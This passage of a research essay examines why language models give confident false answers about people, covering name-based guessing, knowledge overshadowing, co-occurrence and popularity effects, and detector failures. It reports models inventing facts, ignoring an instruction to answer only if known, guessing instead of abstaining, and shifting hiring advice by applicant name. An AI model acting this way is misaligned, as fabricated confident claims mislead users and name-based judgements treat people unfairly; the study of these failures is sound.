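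The once-seen bound does not predict these errors. Each person appeared about 32 times in training, so hardly anyone appeared only once and the bound is close to zero. The bound also covers only questions from the same distribution as the training text, and questions about the strangers came from outside that distribution. Training never penalised a confident answer about a stranger because the training text included no strangers.

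Zucchet and colleagues saw much the same result when they kept adding new people during training, as real training text does, even though doing so ought to discourage such confidence. They call this part of their work preliminary.

Adding the missing facts later was also difficult. When the researchers trained the finished model on facts about new people, it lost much of its accuracy on the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones.

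### Stored but out of reach

The training text contained nothing about Ilario Pestovane, but a model can also fail to give a fact that the text did contain. If the fact appeared only once, for instance in an obituary, the model may not have learned it well enough to reproduce it. A model can also store a fact but fail to retrieve it when asked a particular question. Monperrus's university presumably appears in many places on the web, so the models that got it wrong may have stored it and failed to retrieve it.

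Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) produced this failure deliberately in *Physics of Language Models*. They wrote one biography for each of 100,000 invented people, always with the same six kinds of fact in the same order, and trained a model until it could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. They then trained it on questions and answers about half the people and asked it about the other half. It answered 9.7% correctly, and most of those correct answers were birth dates, which came straight after the name in every biography. A model more than five times as large, which had seen each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

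When each person had five biographies, with different wording and the sentences in a different order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the network's internal values at different points in a biography. In the model that had seen one biography per person, the classifier could barely predict the employer until the word just before it. The model had apparently learned something like "born on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT, therefore works at Meta". A question that gave only the name did not supply enough of the earlier facts this prediction relied on. In the model trained on varied biographies, the classifier could read all six facts almost perfectly before any of them had appeared in the text.

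Mixing questions into the first stage of training also raised accuracy, to 86.6%, even with a single biography per person. Training on varied biographies of some people improved the answers about people who had only one. An obscure person may benefit from the many varied biographies of celebrities on the web, but someone whose only biography appears in identical copies on several sites is still at a disadvantage.

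Large commercial models have the same problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They then asked four questions about the fact without the passage, two of them in reverse. For example, they asked which club hosted Oasis's first gig and, in reverse, which band played its first gig at that club.

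GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. The strongest models were almost as likely to have stored obscure facts as popular ones, but the gap in recall between the two often exceeded 25 percentage points.

The recall test was strict because a model had to answer all four questions correctly. Most people have no Wikipedia page, so these figures do not measure how often a model has stored nothing about a private individual.

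### Repetition before invention

When older and weaker models lacked the right answer, they often repeated themselves instead of inventing one. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) tested several families of open models, including Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3, by having them complete lists that called for more items than existed. One list began by claiming that the Olympic rings have 25 colours. The smallest models mostly repeated items they had already given, while larger ones produced more correct items but also more invented ones.

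What the researchers call degenerate text, which repeats a sentence or pattern with small changes, fell between these extremes. Longer pretraining and training to follow instructions also moved models from repetition towards invention. In the lists about people who did not exist, such as a made-up manga artist, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion weights to over 30% in larger ones. Larger Pythia models also made more false statements in biographies of little-known people.

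Within a single output, a model usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, and finally repeated itself. Raising the temperature reduced repetition but increased invention, which is worse for readers because invented items are much harder to notice than repetition.

These models are now old. Repetition also doesn't always mean that a fact is missing. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes several distinct mechanisms that sustain repetition, and notes that training text contains a lot of it.

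Models still used the simpler fallbacks in later tests. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), models wrote without a set topic, and 6.8% of their outputs contained degenerate text. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), a small Nvidia model was given what looked like a garbled string. It wrote that it should ask for clarification, but then kept analysing the string for another 19,498 tokens, until it reached the length limit.

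Models still often guess even when the prompt lets them decline to answer. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and let models abstain. GPT-5 chose a wrong option 81% of the time. GPT-4o abstained most often, at 38%. This result may not carry over to biographies, because a list of options may encourage a model to pick one, and GPT-5 had made no errors in Monperrus's open-ended test.

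Training can make a model fall back on abstaining, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) shows with a small Qwen model. After training, the model succeeded on 21% of tasks and abstained on 58%. When trained with a standard method instead, the same model abstained on every task in its training set.

### Guess or malfunction?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues that these outputs are "shameless guesses" and that "hallucination" is the wrong word. According to *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the ipSpace blog, his reason is that training rewards correct answers and does not penalise wrong ones. He compares the model to a student who guesses on a test because a blank answer earns nothing.

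Some readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, were not convinced. One objected that the training objective penalises wrong guesses along with everything else. Another pointed out that a model in pretraining only assigns probabilities and never chooses an answer, so it is unclear what penalising guesses would mean at that stage. A third said the model often has the answer but "gets its wires crossed", because asking again often produces the right one.

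Pretraining penalises a model for giving too little probability to the true date, but this doesn't rule out guessing. When nothing in the text identifies the date, the best the model can do is spread its probability over all of them. The program then has to pick one, so the reader sees "3 July" but not its probability, which was perhaps 1 in 365. Much of the apparent confidence comes from this step. Whether a chat model learns to admit its uncertainty depends on later training, including how developers grade its guesses.

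Guessing can also be useful. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on materials science and genomics data, varying the share of facts that appeared only once, then tested them on results that appeared after the training data ended. Models trained with more of these once-seen facts made more correct predictions. Guesses in these fields are sometimes right because unseen answers follow partly from known ones, which isn't true of birthdays.

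The evidence for malfunction is strongest where a model does worse than a sensible guess. Zucchet's model did worse on people it had not seen in training, once its confidence had moved away from the base rates. Missing information also does not explain why a model that has stored a fact gives a different answer. DeepSeek-V3 also did not follow a direct instruction to answer only if it knew. Guo and Li's result makes malfunction harder to identify, since confident errors may result from using limited memory well.

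The cause of a guess affects what is worth trying when someone checks a biography. Asking the model to reason first, or rephrasing the question, might recover Monperrus's university, but no such prompting can recover Pestovane's birthplace. Another attempt will at best produce a different guess.

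## How much does the name alone decide?

A model that has learned nothing about a person can still guess details from the name. Most names are much more common in some countries, languages and generations than in others, and the training text reflects this. A model is therefore likely to give "Italian" a much higher probability after "Ilario" than the word's base rate. Most people called Ilario probably are Italian, so the guess will often be right, and a reader then cannot distinguish it from a fact the model has stored.

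### Right answers from guessable names

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) showed that such guesses had inflated scores on LAMA, a well-known test of factual knowledge. LAMA turns facts into sentences with a gap at the end, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ...". BERT, a Google model trained to fill gaps in text, had scored well enough that LAMA's creators suggested such models might replace some databases of facts.

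BERT correctly gave French for Marais, a French actor, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, who were also French-speaking actors.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed the questions that a name gave away. One filter dropped any question whose answer appeared inside the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. The other filter dealt with people. The researchers had BERT complete sentences like "Jean is a common name in the following language: ..." for each part of a person's name. If the correct answer to the original question was among the top three completions for any part, they dropped the question. These are BERT's scores, in percent:

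| Questions | All | Without answers inside names | Also without guessable personal names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all topics | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Native language | 72.2 | 72.1 | 45.8 |
| Place of birth | 21.1 | 20.6 | 9.8 |
| Place of death | 27.9 | 28.2 | 15.5 |

The first filter caused most of the fall in the overall average, because many topics have nothing to do with people. For questions about people, the second filter mattered far more. The published counts imply that BERT had correctly answered about 92% of the native-language questions this filter removed, and 46% of those that remained. For questions about birthplaces, the figures were about 59% and 10%.

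BERT may have stored some of the removed facts even though they could be guessed from the name. The researchers also tested a version of BERT in which they replaced the person's name with numbers representing the person's Wikipedia page. Removing the guessable questions lowered this version's native-language score only from 85.8% to 81.9%, so without the name, those questions were not much easier than the rest. Its birthplace score fell from 26.4% to 20.3%, which suggests that some of the removed birthplace questions were easier even without the name.

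Newer models can infer much more from names. In *NameBERT*, Ming, Shi and Hu (2026) gave GPT-5 about 4,000 researchers' names and had it choose each person's nationality from 99 countries. It was right 58.6% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing. When they merged the countries into 12 broad groups, accuracy rose to 79.1%. Many mistakes were between related countries, such as Russia and Ukraine, where the name "Andrey Ivanov" occurs in both. The true accuracy may differ somewhat, because they inferred each researcher's nationality from the country of their institution.

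*Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026) reached 81.7% on a different test with 99 nationalities. In its method, a language model lists famous people with the same or a similar name, and a vote is taken among their nationalities. For "Tanaka", the model might list Kakuei Tanaka, a former prime minister of Japan. The result shows how much information about a stranger is available from namesakes, but it doesn't show that a model goes through the same steps when it writes a biography.

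### Surnames that predict the answer

Nobody knows exactly how strongly each surname predicts each birthplace in real training text, so Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) set the strength themselves in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They generated 20,000 fictional people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They trained small networks similar to GPT-2 on 50 differently worded texts about each of 10,000 of these people, then on questions and answers about half of those 10,000.

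With probability ρ (rho), a person received the attribute value assigned to their surname, and otherwise a random one. The surname therefore didn't help predict the attribute when ρ was 0, but it gave the right answer for at least nine people in ten when ρ was 0.9.

The researchers created people the models had never seen by changing the middle names of 2,000 people from the training text. They then asked the models where these people were born. The higher ρ was, the more often the models answered with the city assigned to the surname.

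The researchers also tested whether five existing methods could detect these false answers:

- Perplexity measures how improbable the model's own words were, according to the model.
- Logit entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens.
- Window entropy does the same for short stretches of text.
- The attention score comes from the part of the network that combines information from different tokens.
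- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise false answers from the network's internal values.

Some of these worked well at ρ = 0, but all became less reliable as ρ rose, and most did poorly at ρ = 0.9. To see why, suppose there are 200 possible cities and the model can use only the surname to predict the right one. At ρ = 0, its best prediction gives each city a probability of 0.5%, which is a clear sign of guessing. At ρ = 0.9, it can give the surname's city a little over 90%, which is similar to the probability it would give a memorized fact.

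A new person with a changed middle name still shares a first name and surname with someone in the training text, so the model might have confused the two. But Wang and colleagues found the same decline when they added the fictional people to the training of SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion weights, and tested it on entirely new people.

They then tried refusal training, in which the model learns to answer "I don't know" about people it has not seen. The unknown people had names from the same distribution as the known ones, so the models could not identify them by an unusual name. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Models with a billion weights did no better than models with 100 million.

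Almost all the lost accuracy on known people came from unnecessary refusals. The correlation therefore made it harder for the models to separate known from unknown people, so they refused some questions about people they knew and answered some about people they didn't. One possible reason is that when the surname already predicts most answers, training puts less pressure on the model to memorize individuals. Refusal training also had to cover each kind of question separately, because learning to refuse questions about one attribute barely helped with the others.

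The wording of a question can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues linked particular question templates to one attribute, such as profession. Perplexity separated true from false answers almost perfectly without the link. A strong link made it much worse at this, and again made refusal training less effective.

### Confidence and co-occurrence in GPT-5

Real training text has no adjustable ρ, so Wang and colleagues used co-occurrence in Wikipedia as a substitute. They took questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, and put them to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. They ran each question ten times and kept the most common answer. For the names and terms in the question and that answer, they computed

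overlap = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

and sorted the questions into five groups by this number. In groups with higher overlap, the models rated their own confidence higher and gave the same answer more consistently across the ten runs. The researchers could apply the five detectors only to the two smaller open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3. In the group with the highest overlap, most detectors did barely better than chance.

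When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The term "computer scientist" had an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong society and 0.0099 with the right one. Adve's name had very little overlap with either (0.0006 and 0.0002). Her profession therefore seems a more likely source of the error than her name.

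Overlap is a rough substitute for ρ. It may also be high for subjects that a model has learned well, where confidence is justified. This kind of correlation also can't show that co-occurrence caused a particular error.

### Why a model that generalises has this problem

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, based on a much simpler model. Each person is a point x on a sphere, and the fact to predict is either +1 or −1. In some regions of the sphere a pattern predicts the answer 99% of the time, much as a surname ending in "kov" might predict a Russian birthplace. Elsewhere the two answers are equally likely, so a model can only get it right by memorizing each person. The model outputs a number f(x), whose sign is the answer and whose size, |f(x)|, is the confidence. A detector flags an answer as a hallucination if its confidence is below some threshold.

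For a new person in a region with a pattern, the average answer has a size of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. In the coin-toss region the average is 0. The researchers studied three versions of kernel regression, a method that predicts each point from its similarity to the training points. With enough data, and under some technical conditions, their confidence approaches these values:

| Version | Person from training, no pattern | New person, pattern | New person, no pattern |
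|---|---|---|---|
| Smooths out exceptions | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Only memorizes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Memorizes and generalises | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |

The version that only memorizes makes detection easy because it is confident about nobody outside the training data, but it learns nothing from the pattern. The last version is the most like a language model, since it reproduces every training example and can still predict new ones. It is almost as confident about a new person who fits the pattern as about someone it has memorized, so only a threshold between 0.98 and 1 could separate them.

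Under the theorem, every confident answer about a new person counts as a missed hallucination, although the pattern would make 99% of those answers correct. The theorem shows that confidence is a poor guide to whether the model has learned about a particular person, not that the model's guesses are usually false. It also applies only loosely to real language models, because kernel regression approximates very wide neural networks well only under special conditions, and language models predict tokens from a large vocabulary rather than choosing between two values.

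### People who share a name with someone better known

Some names are strongly associated with one famous person. *You are grounded!* (2020), a study of how given names affect language models, lists Abraham with Lincoln and Adolf with Hitler. GPT-3 associated Kokotajlo's full name with the filmmaker, a reasonable choice without a hint in the question about who was meant.

In a different case, the question contains a hint about which person is meant, but the model ignores it. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this knowledge overshadowing. Suppose the training text has m statements about a filmmaker and n statements about a less famous researcher with the same name. The statements share some tokens, including the name, while others, such as "director" or "AI researcher", distinguish the two people. Overshadowing occurs when a prompt about the researcher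 contains "AI researcher" but the model still gives the filmmaker's answer.

Zhang and colleagues measure this with a relative hallucination rate:

R = p(filmmaker's answer | prompt about the researcher) / p(filmmaker's answer | prompt about the filmmaker)

If the model gives the filmmaker's answer to 90% of prompts about the filmmaker and to 45% of prompts about the researcher, R is 0.5. In their experiments, R depended on three quantities:

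- Relative popularity, P = m/n, is how many statements there are about the better-known person for each one about the other.
- Relative length, L, is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that sets it apart. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", one word out of seven, "singer", rules out the politician Kim Jong Un, so L = 7.
- Model size, S, is the number of weights.

When the researchers changed one quantity and held the other two fixed, R rose in proportion to its logarithm. For popularity, the law is

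R = α log(P/P_c)

where α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. The formulas for L and S have the same form. An increase in P from 5 to 50 therefore adds as much to R as an increase from 10 to 100.

Zhang and colleagues found this law by training models on sentences made of random tokens, which let them control P and L exactly. They then used it to predict the errors of models with up to 13 billion weights after further training on made-up facts in ordinary language. In one example, the training data placed five events in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the models tended to answer "Dubai" whatever the event was. On average, the predicted error rates were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, which would be about four percentage points if the actual rate was 50%.

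That is a close fit for data this different from the random tokens, but the law cannot hold everywhere, because a logarithm grows without limit and R can hardly rise much above 1. The effect of size is also surprising, because larger models usually get more facts right. Zhang and colleagues think larger models compress their training data more strongly and so lose some less common distinctions. They trained their models with many passes over small artificial datasets, so the result does not imply that each new commercial model confuses namesakes more often than the last.

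The researchers offer only a few examples from commercial models. When asked who wrote a less famous paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title, DeepSeek-V3 included Kaplan, who co-wrote a famous paper on scaling laws. GPT-4o said that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box had a 0% chance of being alive. When the researchers made the description of the box much longer and mentioned only once that the cat was dead, the answer became 50%, as in the usual version of the thought experiment. A single mention of someone's profession in a long prompt about a shared name might similarly fail to affect the answer.

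The hint still has some influence on the model's probabilities even when it does not change the answer. Zhang and colleagues exploited this by running the model twice, once with the full prompt and once with a suspected hint hidden. They then scored each possible token y by

log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt without the hint)

with an adjustment for tokens that were probable only under the full prompt. This favours the tokens that the hint made more probable. On their own test with artificial data, it raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 21.6% to 49.5%. It can help only when the prompt contains a useful hint and the model has learned what the hint implies.

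### Wrong names in the right proportions

If models always replaced rare answers with common ones, a model that could not recall a Japanese name might often give an English one. Ming and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose correct answer is a person's name. GPT-4o answered 33.6% correctly. The researchers used their own classifier to sort the correct names and GPT-4o's wrong names into 12 groups by likely origin.

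The mix of origins was largely the same in both. English names were the largest group, but GPT-4o was not most accurate on them. So the errors did not shift strongly towards any one group.

In these questions the model has to produce a name, whereas in Wang's experiments it was given one as a clue. A question about a Japanese prize already suggests a Japanese winner, so a model can name the wrong person and still get the nationality right. Similarly, Monperrus's false universities were still French.

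The comparison covers only the totals, so if GPT-4o replaced French names with Italian ones as often as it did the reverse, the mix would look unchanged. The classifier also puts only about four in five names into the right group. Still, the comparison should have shown a strong general pull towards English names. Overshadowing may well be common when a question closely resembles one about something more famous, without pulling every uncertain answer towards the majority.

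### When is it reasonable to guess from a name?

In Ming and colleagues' data, researchers called "Y. Wang" appear in 14 countries, and 56.5% of them are in China. Their classifier gives China a probability of 55.3%, very close to the group's actual share. But stating that a particular Y. Wang is Chinese will be wrong more than four times in ten. Even a researcher who only wants totals has to keep the probabilities, because labelling each of 1,000 Y. Wangs with the most probable country would put all 1,000 in China, when the true number is about 565. A biography that states the most probable nationality as a fact also discards the probability.

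Specific details are even more likely to be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people with names like Ilario Pestovane's are Italian and that 3% of Italians were born in Naples. "Italian" is then a good guess, but "born in Naples" has only a 2.4% chance of being true. Naples might still be the most probable city, in which case greedy decoding would output it.

The best guess also depends on which population the name is drawn from. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) gives the example of "Lee", which is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries. The best guess for a Lee in a Korean company directory may be a poor one for a Lee in a list of British councillors. Once a model has learned that Daniel Ceccaldi spoke French, his Italian-sounding surname should no longer affect the answer.

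For some questions, even a strong correlation would not justify using the name. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which researchers gave language models applications with the same qualifications under different names. The models' hiring and salary recommendations changed with the name, although the name was no evidence of whether the applicant could do the job. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026), a study of how models process first names, warns that a first name does not determine anyone's ethnicity, abilities or outcomes.

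People can also mistake a model's good guesses for stored personal data. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o predicted 11 of 50 features of ordinary people with at least 60% accuracy. That alone does not show that its training text mentioned these people, since names and base rates may predict some features that well.

Ilario Pestovane does not exist, so even the safest guess, that he is Italian, is no truer than saying he is Norwegian. A model could still truthfully say that the name looks Italian.

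## Do words that often appear together cause wrong answers?

A well-known person's name has associations beyond the country it suggests. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but text about him often mentions Chicago, where he began his political career. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago", it may be because "Obama" and "Chicago" appeared together so often in the training data that the words "born in" had little effect.

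Wrong answers that fit this explanation are easy to find, but showing that co-occurrence caused them is much harder, because right answers usually co-occur with the subject of the question too. For example, articles about Paris mention France partly because Paris is its capital, so a model that answers "France" may have learned the fact or only the association.

### Three shortcuts in BERT

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to separate knowledge from association in BERT and similar gap-filling models. They call the person or thing in the question the subject and the answer the object, and they tested three shortcuts:

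- **Repeating a sentence.** The model gives the object that completed the same sentence in its training text. It may then fail when the wording changes.
- **Following the phrase.** The model gives the object that appears most often with a phrase such as "born in", whoever the subject is.
- **Following the subject.** The model gives the object that appears most often with the subject, whatever the question asks. This is the shortcut that leads from Obama to Chicago.

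The most direct test would be to change the counts in the training text and retrain the model, as Wang and colleagues later did with surnames in small models. Retraining was impractical for the 32 models that Elazar and colleagues studied, so they estimated the effects from sentence counts in BERT's original training text, which was English Wikipedia and a collection of books.

They began with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. In this graph, facts about the world affect how often a subject and an object appear together. The facts, these counts and the phrases writers use determine the sentences in the training text. The training text shapes the model's weights, and the weights and the question produce the answer. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, because it rules out a direct effect.

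The graph shows which quantities are confounders, meaning they could create a misleading link between a shortcut and an answer. For the subject shortcut, the confounder is the number of sentences that the subject and object share. Paris shares 31,535 sentences with France and 3,042 with Germany. Safari, Apple's web browser, shares 269 with Apple and 256 with Google. France is the object that appears most often with Paris, and Apple is the object that appears most often with Safari, but Paris and France share more than a hundred times as many sentences as Safari and Apple.

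The next step, matching, compares each case with a similar one. For the subject shortcut, the researchers compared the top companion with the runner-up while keeping the subject and phrase the same. For the phrase shortcut, they compared the phrase's most common object with its second most common. For repetition, they compared two wordings of the same fact, only one of which had appeared in the training text.

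They then adjusted for the confounders with a standard formula:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

X indicates whether an object is the top companion, Y indicates whether the model gives that object as its answer, and z is the number of shared sentences, grouped into five bands. do(X) means that someone sets X, as in an experiment, instead of just observing it.

This example applies the formula to two bands with invented numbers. In the high band, the model answers with the top companion 50% of the time and with the runner-up 30% of the time. In the low band, it does so 20% and 10% of the time. If 60% of top companions but only 20% of runners-up are in the high band, a raw comparison gives 38% against 14%, a difference of 24 points. Some of that difference arises because top companions are more often in the high band, where both rates are higher. Overall, 40% of the objects are in the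 high band, so the adjusted effect is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 points.

When a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", the word that most often appears with Paris, it may be using the subject shortcut or it may have learned the fact. The researchers therefore wrote 194 "anti-patterns", phrases that call for the same type of answer but probably a different one. When the phrase was "is not the capital of", BERT still answered "France" for Paris. For Safari, changing "is a product of" to "was sold to" changed the answer from Apple to Boeing, which is false but isn't an example of the subject shortcut.

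The results, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Repeating a sentence | Following the phrase | Following the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 retrained versions of BERT-base (average) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained on the same text | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

A program that always followed the subject would score 100 in the last column, and one that always gave the correct answer would score 0.23. Untrained networks scored close to zero there. So BERT seems to have relied partly on words that often appear with the subject, and the larger version did so at least as much as the smaller one. RoBERTa, which has a similar design, relied much more on the phrase. Elazar and colleagues suggest that a difference in the training task may explain this, but they did not test it.

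All these estimates assume that the researchers measured everything that affects both the shortcut and the answer, which no data can confirm. A person's name could be a hidden confounder. Someone with a French name is more likely to appear in text alongside French towns, and a model may also produce a French town from the name alone. The estimated effect of co-occurrence could then include part of the name's effect. Researchers can calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result, but these researchers left that to future work.

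The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of fact. In the 25 retrained models, the subject shortcut had an effect of 57.64 points for capitals and 57.73 for manufacturers, but only 1.93 for place of birth, 1.96 for field of work and 0.01 for occupation. The shortcut therefore had little effect on some of the most important details in a biography. BERT still got most birthplaces wrong, so a small effect does not mean that it had learned these facts.

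Guessing from associations can be reasonable when a fact is missing from the training data, but all the facts in this study came from Wikipedia, so the models had seen them in some form.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because BERT dates from 2018 and has at most a few hundred million weights. The method also needs the training text, which the developers of most current chat models do not release.

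### When a frequent companion replaces the answer

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked for the same problem in models that continue text. They tested four open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, all trained on the Pile, a public 800 GB text collection. For each fact in LAMA, the test that Poerner and colleagues had filtered, Kang and Choi counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object.

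Kang and Choi give a hypothetical example about the capital of Canada. If "Canada" appears with "Toronto" in 246 documents and with "Ottawa" in 19, a model that relies on these counts will answer Toronto.

In the real tests, accuracy fell as the correct object became less common among documents about the subject. This pattern persisted in larger models and after fine-tuning, a further round of training in which the researchers showed the models such facts directly. Two larger OpenAI models had the same pattern, although Kang and Choi had to use the Pile as a stand-in for those models' training text.

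They also counted how many wrong answers were words that appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. In GPT-J, the largest of the four open models, 38% of wrong answers fit this description, and the share was higher for rare facts.

That second result is less informative than it looks. When the right answer rarely appears with the subject, many wrong answers appear with it more often, so a model that chose among plausible words without regard to the counts would also produce more such cases for rare facts. The 38% figure also lacks a comparison with such a model. The other 62% of errors, in which the wrong answer did not appear with the subject more often than the right one, need some other explanation.

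Kang and Choi's attempted remedy comes closer to an experiment because it changed the data. They removed examples with high co-occurrence from the fine-tuning set. The models then memorized more of the rare facts in that set but did not get better at recalling rare facts outside it, so they still relied in general on words that often appear together.

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu also attribute poor learning from fine-tuning to a tendency to learn which words occur together instead of facts. They report that a network encodes the two differently.

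### Popular answers and frequent companions

A wrong answer can also be common in text generally without having any special link to the subject. If a model wrongly gives Chicago as the birthplace of an obscure basketball player, the reason could be that Chicago appears in many articles about that player (co-occurrence) or that Chicago is a big city and is mentioned often everywhere (a base rate).

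Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models who had directed each of 10,964 films, who had performed each of 2,157 songs, and where each of 13,309 basketball players was born. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and co-occurrence by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the film, song or player.

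When ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of November 2023) was wrong, its answer was more popular than the truth in about 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the topic. In about 20% to 40% of cases, its answer appeared with the subject more often than the truth did. The five other models, from the Llama and Qwen families, show how much this depends on the topic:

| Question | Wrong answer more popular than the truth | Wrong answer co-occurred more with the subject |
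|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 48–64% | 4.5–10% |
| Performer of a song | 44–60% | 9–16% |
| Birthplace of a basketball player | 69–79% | 33–47% |

For films and songs, words that often appear together can explain only a small share of these models' errors. They may explain more of the errors about birthplaces, but the counts there are tiny. In half of the questions about players that ChatGPT got wrong, the player and the true birthplace appeared together in at most one article, and the same was true of the player and the false birthplace. A difference between one article and two is weak evidence of a difference in the much larger training text.

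Popularity fits the birthplace errors better. The median false birthplace from ChatGPT had articles in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the median true one. Only 13% of its false birthplaces were distinct, compared with about 80% of its false directors and performers, so it often repeated the same cities. A model that had learned only how common each birthplace is would make much the same errors, because it would favour big cities and mostly be wrong about people from smaller ones.

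The film questions showed the opposite pattern. The median wrong director ChatGPT named had articles in only 5 languages, compared with 21 for the median right one. However, this comparison is based on few errors, because ChatGPT answered 94% of the film questions correctly.

Co-occurrence was more clearly linked to confidence, which the researchers measured as the average probability of the answer's tokens. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers about songs, those that appeared in more articles with the song tended to have higher confidence, with a correlation of 0.66 after adjusting for popularity. The correlation was 0.50 for films but only 0.04 for birthplaces, perhaps because the co-occurrence counts for birthplaces varied so little.

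Even so, correct answers generally shared more articles with the subject than wrong ones did, including when the model's confidence was similar. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether an answer was right. It classified 77.1% of answers correctly using the model's confidence alone, and 82.6% when it also used the number of shared articles, though the gain for birthplaces was only about one percentage point.

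These results don't show that popularity or co-occurrence caused the errors. The researchers had no access to the training text, and they did not calculate how often a wrong answer would be more popular than the correct one by chance. The next study shows how much leaving out that calculation can matter.

### When the famous candidate is the wrong one

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested recent models on pairs of similar scientists. They chose the pairs by comparing profiles of 9,090 scientists, which were based on Wikipedia and left out names. For each pair, Google's Gemini model then wrote a short description that fitted both scientists, followed by a fact that ruled out one of them. In one question, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the description is of a theoretical physicist and foreign member of the Royal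 Society who never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Einstein received the prize, so the answer is Witten.

The researchers expected mistakes where a familiar association pointed to the wrong candidate. One simple version of this idea is that models prefer the more famous name. They scored fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page, and found the opposite of a preference for fame. These are the error rates over 2,925 questions, with the models set to do little or no reasoning first:

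| Model | Wrong candidate more famous | Wrong candidate not more famous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 1.8% | 3.5% |

The direction was the same when the models reasoned for longer.

This need not contradict *Popular but Wrong*, because the two studies measured different things. Ni and colleagues counted how many of the wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones, while Hu and colleagues calculated how often the model was wrong across all the questions. Hu and colleagues' data also allow the first kind of count. When DeepSeek V3.2 was wrong without reasoning, it had picked the more famous scientist 57% of the time. This is not evidence of a preference for fame, because the wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of all the questions. Without a similar baseline, the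 40% to 70% for ChatGPT could reflect a strong preference for popular answers, a weak one or none.

The tasks also differ. An open question about a birthplace requires the model to produce a city's name, which favors well-known cities. In the scientist test, both names are in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall either one.

The test also depends on a fact that rules out the wrong candidate, such as Einstein's Nobel Prize. Models generally know more about famous people, so fame may make the wrong candidate easier to eliminate. Hu and colleagues found support for this when they asked separately about the deciding fact for each candidate. When a model got only one of these two questions right, it made more errors on the main question if it had missed the fact about the wrong candidate. This held in all eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning,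 the error rate was 46% when it missed the fact about the wrong candidate and 32% when it missed the one about the right candidate.

Missing knowledge did not explain all the errors. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. Putting both profiles in the prompt reduced its overall error rate from 23.9% to 0.2%.

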